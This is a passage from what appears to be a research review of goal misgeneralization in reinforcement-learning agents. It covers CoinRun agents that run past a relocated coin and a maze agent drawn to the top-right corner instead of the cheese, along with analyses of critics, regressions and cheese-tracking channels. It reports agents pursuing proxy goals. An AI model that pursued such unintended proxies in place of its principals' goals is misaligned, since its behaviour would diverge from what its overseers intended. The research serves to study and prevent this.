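| 100,000 | 99.3 | 84 (70–96) |

All the networks completed more than 99 per cent of their own training levels, so training performance would not have revealed the difference. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps were left. Its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

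The two measures did not always rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, performance on new levels improved by 11 percentage points, but the interpretability scores did not improve. At 3,000 training levels, the agents completed 90 per cent of new levels, although the researchers could interpret only about a third of their features.

The team acknowledged several weaknesses in this experiment. The scoring was subjective, and one researcher gave 52.5 per cent to the same 100-level network that the other gave 8.75 per cent. The researchers could sometimes guess a network's number of training levels from the smoothness of its value estimate. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it. The team called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

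### Later evidence on diversity

Henighan, Carter and colleagues found a similar change in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), using a much simpler network for which they knew the true features in advance. Each example was a list of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the network had to compress it to two numbers, then reconstruct it. With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction in the two-dimensional space, and the way it represented the underlying features looked chaotic. With many examples, it represented five of the features cleanly and largely ignored the rest. With training sets of intermediate size, its internals were messier and its errors on new examples were larger.

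Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and varied how often each feature occurred. The clean features appeared once the training data contained each feature about ten times. This suggests that clean features depend on how often each feature occurs in different combinations, not just on the number of examples. The network reconstructs lists and has no policy or reward, so the result supports the team's reasoning but doesn't test it on agents.

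Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, used only ten CoinRun levels and trained five agents for a million steps each, compared with about two billion for the 2020 network. One agent used DQN, one used ordinary PPO, and three received extra reward for curiosity, such as for reaching frames that a second network predicted badly. Pandev drew heat maps of the parts of the picture that most affected each agent's output. The maps for one of the agents rewarded for curiosity came to focus on platform edges and collectible objects, while the DQN agent's maps stayed diffuse.

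According to the diversity hypothesis, training on ten levels should produce few interpretable features. Pandev's heat maps don't contradict this, because they show which parts of a picture matter to the output, but not whether any channel responds to the same kind of object in every level. An agent that had memorised ten levels might well use the platform edges as landmarks. Pandev also measured how neatly compressed frames clustered, but a separate network compressed them, using frames collected from each agent's play, so the scores describe the frames each agent reached more than the agent's own features. The DQN agent did well on one clustering measure, but Pandev attributed this to narrow, overfitted representations. A proper test of the hypothesis would be to train the same agents on different numbers of levels and examine their channels.

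### What the hypothesis implies for a coin that never moved

CoinRun arranges its objects in very diverse ways overall, so the hypothesis predicts interpretable object features, and the coin feature seems to be one. But the coin was always at the end of the level. If diversity has to hold for each object separately, training did not require the network to distinguish the coin from the wall beside it, and a single feature for "coin at the end of a level" would have worked just as well during training.

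A sign that the level is nearly over helps the critic estimate future reward, but an actor that is already running right may have little use for it. The hypothesis could therefore explain why a coin feature exists without implying that the agent pursues coins. After training agents with some randomly placed coins, Langosco and colleagues wrote that preventing goal misgeneralization takes "diversity of a different sort" from varied level layouts. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues called for research into how often features that stay fixed in training lead to misgeneralized goals when they later vary.

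Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for signs of the coin inside an agent that had trained only with coins at the right-hand end. They wanted the agent to ask an expert for help when it met a coin somewhere else. To see how well this could work, they trained two helper networks to decide when to call the expert, using levels with randomly placed coins. One helper received the game picture, and the other the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer. The helper given the picture called the expert in 11.4 per cent of time steps with a coin present and in none without one. The one given activations did so in 6.1 per cent of steps with a coin and 13.4 per cent without one, mostly near ledges.

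Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal representations do not capture the coin's existence. An anomaly detector that used the same layer supports this conclusion, since its requests for help did not correlate with the appearance of a misplaced coin. These results may not conflict with the coin feature in the 2020 network, because that feature was in the third convolutional layer, far from the output. Later layers could merge the coin and the wall into a general signal that the end is near, or discard the coin. The helper may also have ignored some information about coins because requesting help near ledges, where many of the coins were, already worked well. Training a simple classifier on each layer to detect whether a coin is in view would show where, if anywhere, the information disappears.

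## What happened when the coin was moved

An agent that pursues the coin should go to it wherever it is. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues tested whether a CoinRun agent does this by training it on ordinary levels and then moving the coin. A 2022 revision of the paper, with Langosco as first author, replaced the term "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization" and examined the critic more closely.

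### Running past the coin

The agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The test levels had new layouts, with the coin at a random position the character could reach. New layouts alone should make little difference after training on that many levels, so a large change in the results would have to come from the coin's position.

In the test levels, the agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

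Koch and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. In a capability failure, the character dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In an objective failure, it reaches the end without the coin, which takes about as much skill as finishing an ordinary level. Later researchers have made similar checks when comparing training methods. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, also measures how well each policy achieves the proxy goal, the unintended one it may have learned, and how well it performs on levels where the two goals do not conflict. A policy that scores well on both measures but earns little of the intended reward is capable and is pursuing a different goal.

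Koch and colleagues say that an agent has a behavioural objective when describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it does. They took this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the intentional stance. They do not assume that the network represents the objective internally, so their result leaves open whether it does.

### Coins collected by accident

A character that runs from one end of a level to the other will touch many coins without aiming for them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained their own agent on ordinary levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time. A program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it 55.50 per cent of the time. A success rate above 50 per cent is therefore poor evidence that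 an agent is looking for coins.

The trained agent still did 3.63 percentage points better than the program. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was plausibly because the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because the agent is not only better at the game than the program but can also see the coin.

Making the coin invisible is a better control because the agent keeps all its skills, so any drop in the number of coins it collects must come from no longer seeing them. In the 2022 version of the paper by Koch and colleagues, the agent missed slightly fewer coins than a policy that could not see them, so seeing the coin may have affected the agent, but only a little.

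In some levels, the agent also passed up coins that were easy to get. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, the agent has run past the coin, which is still in view, and is jumping up and down against the right-hand wall. In another, it stays on the left side of the level and won't go near some monsters, even though the coin is within reach. An agent that they had retrained to collect coins jumped straight to it. Touching the coin ends the level, so the monsters beyond it matter only to an agent that has to get past them.

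### A replication with a different algorithm

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with an LSTM, a component that carries information from one frame to the next. They trained ten agents with different random seeds, tested each on 1,000 episodes, and averaged the results.

The agents trained with the coin at the end of the level again ran to the end and usually ignored a coin in the middle. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, the average reward barely changed. They concluded that these agents collected coins only by running into them on the way.

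The replication makes it unlikely that the original result was an accident of one training run or a peculiarity of PPO. It also makes the original agent's lack of memory a less likely cause. A network without memory has no information about a coin that has left the screen, so it could not turn back for one even if it was otherwise good at finding coins. The agents with an LSTM could in principle remember a coin they had passed, but they scored no better than if they had never seen it.

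### Training with a few misplaced coins

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin randomly placed in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of training levels, then tested them all on levels where the coin was always randomly placed. Agents trained with random coins in 2 per cent of levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) ran past the coin to the end about a third as often as agents trained with none. The rate continued to fall as the share of levels with random coins rose.

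Failures of capability became more common over the same range. This may be because a few misplaced coins teach an agent that it sometimes has to do something other than run right, without teaching it to do so safely. The counts can't confirm this, because they don't show what the agents were attempting when they died or got stuck.

Shah and colleagues placed every training coin in the last part of the level, choosing among positions spaced 10 per cent of the level's length apart. When the coins were spread over the last 20 per cent, the agents collected coins anywhere in a test level, including the first 80 per cent, where they had never seen one during training.

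This is less surprising because CoinRun's view moves with the character, so a coin halfway through a level can look much like one four-fifths of the way through. The agents needed a reason during training to respond to a coin that was not beside the end wall. A coin a little before the wall provides one, because an agent that runs past it gets no reward.

Armstrong and colleagues changed an agent's goal after its original training. Their method, ACE, compared rewarded and unrewarded frames from ordinary levels with frames from 50 of the altered levels, for which it had no rewards. It produced two reward functions that both fitted the original training. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one high-scoring picture for each.

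After 100,000 more steps of training on the coin version, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The standard agent had trained for 200 million steps, 2,000 times as many. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how it arrived at its two candidates, but the result still suggests that the original training had provided most of the skills needed to collect coins. This matters because the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. The paper provisionally counts an agent as capable of a task if a little further training is enough for it to do the task well.

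None of these three teams compared the internal features of agents that ran past the coin with those of agents that had learned to collect it. Their experiments therefore do not show whether the additional training created a new coin feature or led the policy to use an existing one.

### The network with the coin feature also ignores the coin

All these agents were newly trained, so the network with the known coin feature might still have behaved differently. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had found that feature and published the network's weights with their article *Understanding RL Vision*. The researchers who moved the coin in 2021 ran this network on their altered levels. Like their own agent, it ran past the coin to the end of the level unless it hit the coin by accident.

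The agent's network has a channel that responds to coins, and in ordinary levels this response raises the critic's estimate of future reward. Yet the same agent does not go to the coin when it is moved elsewhere. Someone who found the channel first and took it as evidence that the agent wanted coins would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

The researchers described what the network did but did not give a count of levels. Their description shows that the agent does not reliably pursue coins, but finding out whether the coin feature affects its route at all would require a count, with an invisible coin for comparison.

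The explanation could be that the critic still valued a misplaced coin while the actor ignored it, or that neither responded to it. The researchers looked for evidence in three places.

They began with attribution. The coin, which usually had a positive attribution in ordinary levels, generally had none in the altered ones.

If the coin's contribution to the critic's value estimate disappears when the coin moves, it must have depended on something else about the scene, such as the wall or the coin's position on the screen. This rules out the simplest account, in which the coin and the wall each add a fixed amount to the estimate.

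The coin's position on the screen could matter. Once the agent runs past a coin, the coin moves into the left half of the view, where coins never appeared during training. The coin channel may still respond to it there, but training never adjusted the dense layers' weights for that half in response to a coin. This could not explain a missing attribution for a coin still ahead of the agent.

The researchers also repeated the search for features with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) on the altered levels. In the original analysis, only one feature had clearly detected coins, but now several had many coins among their strongest examples. Some of these mixed coins with buzzsaws, and others with coloured ground. The researchers called the results somewhat inconclusive. The network seemed sensitive to coins in some way, but how it detected them depended on what was around them.

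The new list does not prove that the coin channel had stopped detecting coins. Both analyses used the same network weights, and only the frames differed. An NMF direction summarises how activations or attributions vary across a particular set of frames, so a different set can give different directions even if every channel works as before.

The clearest evidence came from plotting the value estimate over one run through an altered level. The estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the far right wall than when it saw the coin. The researchers thought it plausibly rose a little for the coin too, but were not certain. They concluded that the critic and the actor had both come to favour the end of the level over the coin.

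### Jacob Hilton's reply

Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to the 2020 study, agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the analysis of its internals.

The researchers had changed more than the coin's position. The 2020 network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which leaves out the two speed squares. This made every frame unfamiliar to the network, even when no coin was in view.

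The missing squares could matter for the coin feature in particular, because the same channel also responds to one of them. Without that square, the later layers don't receive that response, and because the value estimate depends on all the activations together, this could change the attribution of a coin elsewhere in the picture.

Hilton pointed out that his team had published weights for both versions of the game, and suggested an ablation, an experiment that removes one factor to measure its effect. Running the same analysis on a network trained on the Procgen version would leave the coin's position as the main change. If the coin's attribution still disappeared, the missing squares could not be the cause.

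Another problem was that the researchers used the altered levels both to choose the NMF directions and to measure attribution. The coin direction might still have contributed to the value estimate in those levels, but too weakly for NMF to select it. NMF minimises squared error, so if all of a feature's attributions fall by half, leaving that feature out adds only about a quarter as much error as before. Hilton suggested choosing the directions from ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution in the altered ones.

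If the coin direction did turn out to contribute less, Hilton expected the cause to be a mixture of a weaker response in the channel and less use of that response by later layers. "Coin" is the right label if the channel responds equally to coins everywhere, even if the critic uses that response only at the end of a level. If the channel responds much less to coins without a wall nearby, "coin beside a wall" would be a better label.

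Hilton also warned against reading too much into the coins that appeared in several of the new features. A feature that responds mainly to coloured ground, and slightly more when a coin is present, may have coins in most of its strongest examples, just as buzzsaws filled the examples for "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

Given these objections, the analysis could have missed a working coin feature and made other features look more related to coins than they were. The objections don't weaken the finding about behaviour, which didn't depend on NMF or attribution. They also matter less for the plot of the value estimate, which used neither method, although the missing squares could have affected that too.

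No one appears to have published the ablation. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's list *200 COP in MI* includes a more ambitious problem, which is to build on the 2020 team's techniques and predict that a CoinRun agent will misgeneralize. *RL interpretability*, a public page for tracking work on Nanda's problems, lists no work on this one. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since researchers do not have to register there.

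To predict the result successfully, an investigator would have to work from ordinary levels, before anyone moved the coin. The coin's positive attribution in those levels would be misleading on its own, so the investigator would also need to find out how the value estimate changes when the coin and the wall appear separately, and whether either affects the policy.

### What the critic values

Koch and colleagues ran the first part of this test on their own agent for the 2022 version of the paper. They collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared the critic's average value estimates.

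The critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage. The comparison included coins far from the end and ends without a coin, neither of which occurs in ordinary training levels. Because the coin and the end wall always appeared together in training, the critic could have linked reward to either or both. It seems to have linked it almost entirely to the end of the level.

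The finding is about averages, which would hide it if a coin raised the estimate in some images and lowered it in others. The 2020 network may also divide the credit differently. A similar comparison of its value estimates with and without a coin would check this more directly than attribution.

To find out what about the end of the level raised the estimate, they measured how sensitive the estimate was to small changes in each pixel. The resulting maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and sometimes enemies and buzzsaws too. Like the 2020 team, they found the signs of the attributions hard to understand, so they used only the sizes.

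Koch and colleagues acknowledge that, judging by the maps alone, the coin could still matter somewhat to the value estimate. The maps also rely on plain gradients, which can miss an object whose effect has levelled off. The comparison of images with and without coins avoids this problem because the whole coin is either present or absent.

### What the actor does at the wall

In ordinary levels, an agent heading for the end wall looks the same as one that just moves right, because the wall stops both. Even the agent that kept jumping against the wall with the coin behind it could have been doing either.

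To separate the two, Koch and colleagues let the character walk through the end wall. The critic's value estimates were highest when the character was touching the wall but had not yet passed it. In one typical episode, the estimate peaked at around time step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually is in training. An actor aiming for the situations with the highest value estimates would have stopped there or come back after going through.

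The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. The true rate for levels like these is therefore very likely above 97 per cent. Koch and colleagues concluded that the critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. They described the actor's objective as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The actor and the critic can disagree like this because the critic influences the actor only during training, and only in situations the agent reaches. Ordinary levels end when the character touches the coin, and no character ever got past the wall. The actor therefore had no chance to learn to stop at the wall or turn back.

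Detecting the wall was also less useful to the actor than to the critic. If moving right was a good choice almost everywhere in training, the actor could do well by moving right and avoiding hazards, without distinguishing the wall from the rest of the level.

Koch and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that the agent learned to go right because that is such a simple rule for choosing actions. The agent's behaviour at the permeable wall supports that idea, but it does not show that moving right is a goal in any strong sense. The space beyond the wall was unfamiliar to the network, and the agent could have kept moving right out of habit because nothing in the new image triggered a different action. A fixed set of reactions, such as moving right unless there is a hazard ahead, would produce the same behaviour.

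"The end of the level" is therefore too coarse a label for this agent's goal. It describes the critic fairly well if it means the area just before the wall, but the actor has no such destination. Koch and colleagues tested their formal definition in a grid world where they allowed only goals of reaching a particular square, so moving in one direction could not count as a goal.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) sets out a more general test of what an agent intends and applies it to Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents. Under this test, an agent intends an outcome if it would change its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. An agent that runs to the end of the level to get the coin should have no reason to keep running once it is guaranteed the coin. The agent trained on ordinary levels would behave the same way even with that guarantee, so by this test it did not intend to get the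 coin. The agent trained with coins in various positions stops heading for the end if the coin is directly in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

The permeable wall is a rough version of the same test for a different outcome, reaching the wall. An agent that ran right to reach the wall would have had no reason to continue once it got there, but Koch and colleagues' agent continued all 114 times.

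## What the maze agent heads for, measured from its behaviour

In CoinRun training, the coin was almost always in one place, and the agents learned to run past it. The maze experiments began the same way, but the researchers then varied the cheese's position slightly during training. The resulting agents went to the cheese only some of the time, which made their goal harder to identify.

### Where the labels "cheese" and "top-right corner" came from

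Langosco and colleagues based the maze experiment on a proposal by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then placed the cheese at random. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. From this behaviour, they identified the corner as its behavioural objective, a label that worked well for this agent.

The next networks were trained with cheese in the top-right *n*×*n* region of the maze, for a series of region sizes. Agents trained with larger regions more often found cheese that was placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the corner is an imperfect guide to the cheese whenever the cheese's position varies.

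Mini and colleagues looked briefly at the rest of the series. The networks with *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region, but those with *n* = 3 or more did so at least sometimes. With *n* = 3, the training cheese was never more than two squares from the corner in either direction, and this small variation led to some cheese-seeking elsewhere in the maze, but not reliably.

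The researchers chose *n* = 5 for detailed study because that network misgeneralizes and its behaviour in a maze is easy to draw and interpret. It was also the first network they tried, so they did not select it from the series based on its results.

### How many training mazes have to separate the cheese from the corner

The *n*×*n* series varied how far from the corner the cheese was placed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* instead varied how often it was placed away from the corner. The researchers built their own maze game, in which the usual place for the cheese is the top-left corner. They put the cheese elsewhere in a share α of the training mazes, and tested the agents on mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

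Agents trained in the ordinary way, on mazes drawn from a fixed mixture, still went to the corner in the test mazes until α reached about 10 per cent. The threshold was only about 1 per cent in a version of the game where the cheese usually sits on a dish and the proxy goal is "go to the dish".

Rare training mazes in which the proxy and the intended goal differ may not be enough to prevent misgeneralization. Suppose these mazes make up a fraction α of the training mazes, and the return from each maze lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any agent whose average return is within ε of the best, it can stop at this one whenever α ≤ ε. Misgeneralization is therefore possible in such cases, though the calculation doesn't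 show that it will happen.

The researchers' remedy is to train on the mazes where the agent has most to gain. They measure this by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a maze θ and the return of the current policy π:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. In the idealised version of training, an adversary picks the mixture of mazes on which the agent's regret is highest, and training minimises regret on that mixture. The best policy has zero regret in every maze, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture, including the one it meets after training.

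Practical methods approximate the adversary by storing mazes with high estimated regret and replaying them, and some also edit the stored mazes to make new ones. All the versions the researchers tried produced cheese-seeking agents when α was 1 per cent, and some did so at lower values. But the methods depend on good estimates of regret. In a harder game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, so the method underestimated the return that was possible.

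The researchers tested each agent in a single wall layout with the cheese in 122 different positions. Agents trained with a higher α or a more advanced method reached the cheese in more of those positions. These results come from one training run per setting, but they suggest that agents seek the cheese in gradually more of the maze as training improves, which would leave many agents between the two labels.

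The agent with *n* = 5 is also an in-between case, but for a different reason. In most of its training mazes the cheese was not on the corner square, so an agent that went there and stopped would often have missed it. But the cheese was always near the corner. Moving the cheese in a high share of training mazes may therefore do little to teach an agent to reach distant cheese if the cheese is only ever moved a short way.

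### What predicts whether the agent reaches the cheese

To measure the behaviour of the *n* = 5 network, Mini and colleagues generated 10,000 random mazes and ran the agent once in each. They kept only mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split. They also discarded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, because those resemble the training mazes. This left 5,239 runs.

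The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The standard description of this agent, that it ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, is therefore wrong for most of these mazes.

They then tried to predict the outcome from distances in the maze, using logistic regression. This method gives each distance $x_i$ a weight $b_i$ and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

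$$P(\text{reaches cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3)}}$$

A negative weight means a greater distance makes the agent less likely to reach the cheese. The researchers used a version of the method that also penalises large weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful distances to zero. They fitted the weights on 80 per cent of the mazes and tested the predictions on the rest, repeating this with ten random splits.

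Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing "reaches cheese" would be right 71.4 per cent of the time, so using the distances removes a little over a third of the errors. Perfect prediction is impossible because the agent's actions are partly random.

| Distance | Weight | Accuracy with this distance alone (%) | Accuracy with only the other two (%) |
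|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 77.3 | 75.9 |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 75.4 | 81.9 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 76.1 | 81.7 |

All three weights are negative, so the agent is more likely to get cheese that is close to the decision square or the top-right corner. The cheese's distance to the corner matters most for the predictions. The effect of this distance is odd if the agent is choosing between two destinations, since in all these mazes it must leave the path to the corner to get the cheese.

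In one maze from the team's forum post, the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it doesn't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner. Plots of a further 10,000 mazes, which the team posted in the comments, show the same pattern. The agent always found cheese within the 5×5 training region, and its success rate fell, though not linearly, as the cheese moved further away.

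### Checking distances that vary together

Many of these distances are strongly correlated. Cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far from it in a straight line (the correlation is 0.886). This collinearity, which also affects CoinRun's coin and wall, can even give a distance the wrong sign in the regression.

The variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, is a standard measure of the problem, where $R^2$ is the share of a predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. A correlation of 0.886 on its own gives a factor of about 4.7, and statisticians commonly treat anything above 4 as a warning. Of Mini and colleagues' 11 candidate variables, six individually beat the baseline. Two of those six measured the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and were nearly identical, so each had a factor of about 108.

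They responded by looking for predictors whose coefficients kept the same sign regardless of which other variables were included. They refitted the six-variable regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and also ran regressions on 200 random subsets of the six variables. Only the coefficients for the three distances in the table kept their signs throughout. In an earlier check, described in the comments on the team's forum post, the coefficient for the distance from the cheese to the corner did change sign a few times. That is not surprising, because the same regression included a near-copy of that variable. The effect of this distance is obvious in the plots.

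Stable signs show that a relationship is consistent, but not that the agent responds to that particular distance. The evidence for the number of steps is more direct. The team compared two mazes with the same straight-line distances but different path lengths to the cheese, and the agent was much less likely to go for the cheese in the maze with the longer path.

### Why straight-line distance should not matter

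The straight-line distance to the cheese is irrelevant to an agent that plans its route, because the mouse cannot walk through walls and discounting depends only on the number of steps. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.999, cheese 10 steps away is worth 9.90 and cheese 40 steps away is worth 9.61, whether it is just behind a wall or on the other side of the maze.

By the same figures, even the number of steps should matter very little. The corner gives no reward, so an agent that only maximized reward would go to the cheese at either distance. A longer path can make the agent less likely to reach the cheese only if something else attracts it or if it is more likely to take a wrong turn on the way.

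Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance helped predict the agent's choice even after controlling for the number of steps. They inferred that the agent, although it sees the whole maze at once, responds partly to how close the cheese looks in the picture. They call its pursuit of cheese "perceptually activated".

This is the least secure of the three effects. Leaving straight-line distance out of the regression lowers accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent, a difference of about 37 mazes in 5,239. When the team repeated the analysis on a second set of 10,000 runs, the distance did not help in some of the regressions. A nonlinear relationship between the number of steps and the agent's choice could also produce the effect. The regression allows only a linear relationship on its underlying scale, so straight-line distance, which is correlated with the number of steps, could make up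 some of the difference.

The team also ran the three-distance regression on the networks from *n* = 3 to *n* = 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The weights for steps and for the distance from the cheese to the corner were negative in all thirteen networks, but the weight for straight-line distance from the decision square was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. These estimates are rough because each used so few mazes. For *n* = 5, straight-line distance got about twice the weight of steps, but in the larger sample it got slightly less weight than steps.

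The weight on distance to the corner stayed large even at *n* = 15, when the training region covered all of every maze up to 15×15. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that agents rely on location until the region is very large.

### The fourth predictor in the earlier analysis

The team's first published figures, in the forum post of March 2023, came from a different set of mazes. A regression fitted on 8,000 runs and tested on 2,000 others correctly predicted whether the agent got the cheese 83.3 per cent of the time, compared with 69.1 per cent for always guessing that it did.

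That regression's fourth predictor was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right corner region. Its weight was positive, so the agent seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was further from the corner. The team had expected the opposite, because a choice near the corner is more like the situations in which the agent had earned its reward. When distance was the only predictor, its weight was negative, as expected.

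After a reader warned about correlated predictors, the team reanalysed the data and concluded that the fourth effect was a statistical artefact. In the later paper, the distance from the decision square to the corner is, on its own, a slightly worse predictor than always guessing "reaches cheese".

But another reader had offered an explanation for the positive sign. If a longer walk to the cheese makes the agent less likely to go there, a longer walk to the corner should make it less likely to go to the corner, and so more likely to take the cheese. A single-variable regression can hide a real influence that appears only when other distances are held constant. The change of sign is a good reason not to rely on the fourth predictor, but it does not prove that the agent ignores its distance from the corner.

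### Mazes in which the agent heads for neither

A single run shows only one of the paths the agent might take, so the team placed the mouse on each free square of a maze, ran the network once for each position, and drew an arrow there. The arrow's horizontal component is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical component is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. The arrows show where the agent tends to go from each square, but a missing arrow can mean either that the agent would stay still or that opposite moves are equally likely.

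Some of these maps fit the two labels poorly. In one maze, the agent heads for the corner even from only three squares north of the cheese. In others, it reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. Sometimes it follows the path towards the top right but stops short of the corner, and in one maze it settles towards the bottom right.

Mini and colleagues expected the agent to have two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the top-right corner, so they at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. They corrected this in the forum post, writing that the agent's goals are "richer" than these two, though they still thought it had some kind of top-right goal.

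The correction also affects how to read the regressions. They predict whether the agent reached the cheese, and every other ending counts as a failure, whether the agent went to the corner, stopped halfway or wandered. They therefore give no direct evidence that the agent pursues the corner when it doesn't reach the cheese.

### Did training choose between goals that earned the same reward?

A common explanation of goal misgeneralization is that several goals earn the maximum reward in training, and the agent happens to learn the wrong one. Alex Turner, who supervised the maze project, argued in a comment on the forum post that this cannot fully explain the *n* = 5 case.

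With *n* = 1, going to the corner and going to the cheese both earn full reward, so training does not distinguish between them. With *n* = 5, an agent that goes to the corner may still be several squares from the cheese, so going to the corner does not maximise reward. If training selected only for goals that maximise reward, and the network's built-in tendencies only broke ties between them, Turner would expect the agent to always go to the cheese. It does not, and Turner concluded that it had learned several goals, some of which would not maximise reward if pursued alone.

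Another commenter asked whether anyone held the view that Turner was attacking. The commenter argued that if training put reward strictly first and a network's built-in tendencies only broke ties, training would nearly always produce a network that memorised its data, which few people predict. The commenter therefore thought it was already clear that these tendencies do more than break ties. Turner had aimed the argument at "extremely confident" versions of the view, so the disagreement is partly about how many people hold them.

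The argument rules out "the corner" as a complete description of what the agent learned, but the behaviour could still be explained by two whole policies doing equally well in training. An agent could head for the top-right region and then go to the cheese once it was near. Because every training maze with *n* = 5 had the cheese in that region, such an agent would collect it as reliably as one that sought cheese everywhere. The two would behave differently only when the cheese was somewhere else.

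### Several goals or one policy

Turner's team interpreted the agent through shard theory, which says that training gives an agent several influences on its decisions, called "shards", each active only in some situations. A shard should activate in situations like those in which the agent earned reward. On this view, the maze agent has one shard that draws it towards the cheese, more strongly when the cheese is near the mouse or the top-right corner, and another that draws it towards the top right.

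This fits the two best-supported effects in the regressions. It also led to a prediction before the project began, when Turner proposed testing whether straight-line distance would matter with the number of steps held constant. The prediction's success is stronger evidence than an explanation made up afterwards, but it concerns the least secure of the three effects. The fourth predictor had the opposite sign from what the team expected, and they later set it aside.

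A simpler interpretation is that the agent has one policy that responds differently to different mazes. The rule "go up and to the right, but turn off for cheese that is close or near the top right" accounts for most of what the regressions found, without dividing the agent into parts that each have a goal. Any policy whose behaviour depends on the maze could be described as switching between several goals, so this dependence alone is not evidence for shard theory.

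Even a single fixed goal could explain some of the pattern. Suppose an agent gained a little for each step it spent near the top-right corner and a fixed bonus for touching the cheese, but did not take into account that the cheese ends the game. It would avoid long detours because they delay reaching the corner, but it would accept detours that kept it near the corner. This would produce both of the firm effects but not an effect of straight-line distance from the decision square, so it matters a lot whether that effect is real.

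Later work has continued to test whether cheese-seeking depends on the situation. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that the cheese has an area of influence within which it significantly affects the agent's decisions. It also notes that it is still an open question what a shard would consist of inside a network. An area of influence would fit a single policy that responds to nearby cheese just as well as it would fit shards.

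The readings differ more clearly in what they imply about the network's internals. If cheese-seeking is a separate influence, an investigator should be able to weaken or redirect it without affecting the pull towards the top right or the agent's ability to navigate a maze. Records of the agent's paths cannot show whether this is possible, but the network has channels that track the cheese's position, and an investigator can change their activations while the agent plays.

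## Channels that follow the cheese, and how they were tested

Mini and colleagues looked for channels that track the cheese about halfway through the maze network, among the 128 channels just after the first residual addition in the second block. No connection bypasses this point, so any information the later layers use about the walls, the mouse or the cheese has to pass through these channels.

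### Finding the channels by eye

The team ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese to see which activations changed. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, looked through the affected channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations at the cheese (usually about 0.6) and negative ones elsewhere (usually about −0.2).

The researchers had written a maze editor and a display that updated a channel's activations whenever the maze changed. When they moved the cheese to the left, the positive activations in channel 55 also moved left. They checked all 128 channels by eye and found eleven "cheese-tracking" channels that behaved this way: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

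This is better evidence for a label than the CoinRun patches, because every coin in those patches was at the end of a level. But the researchers had no numerical rule for deciding whether a channel followed the cheese, so they could have missed channels that follow it weakly or along with other things.

It is also unsurprising that some channels follow the cheese, since the channels at this layer still preserve position. Cheese in the middle of the picture can affect only about 100 of a channel's 256 activations.

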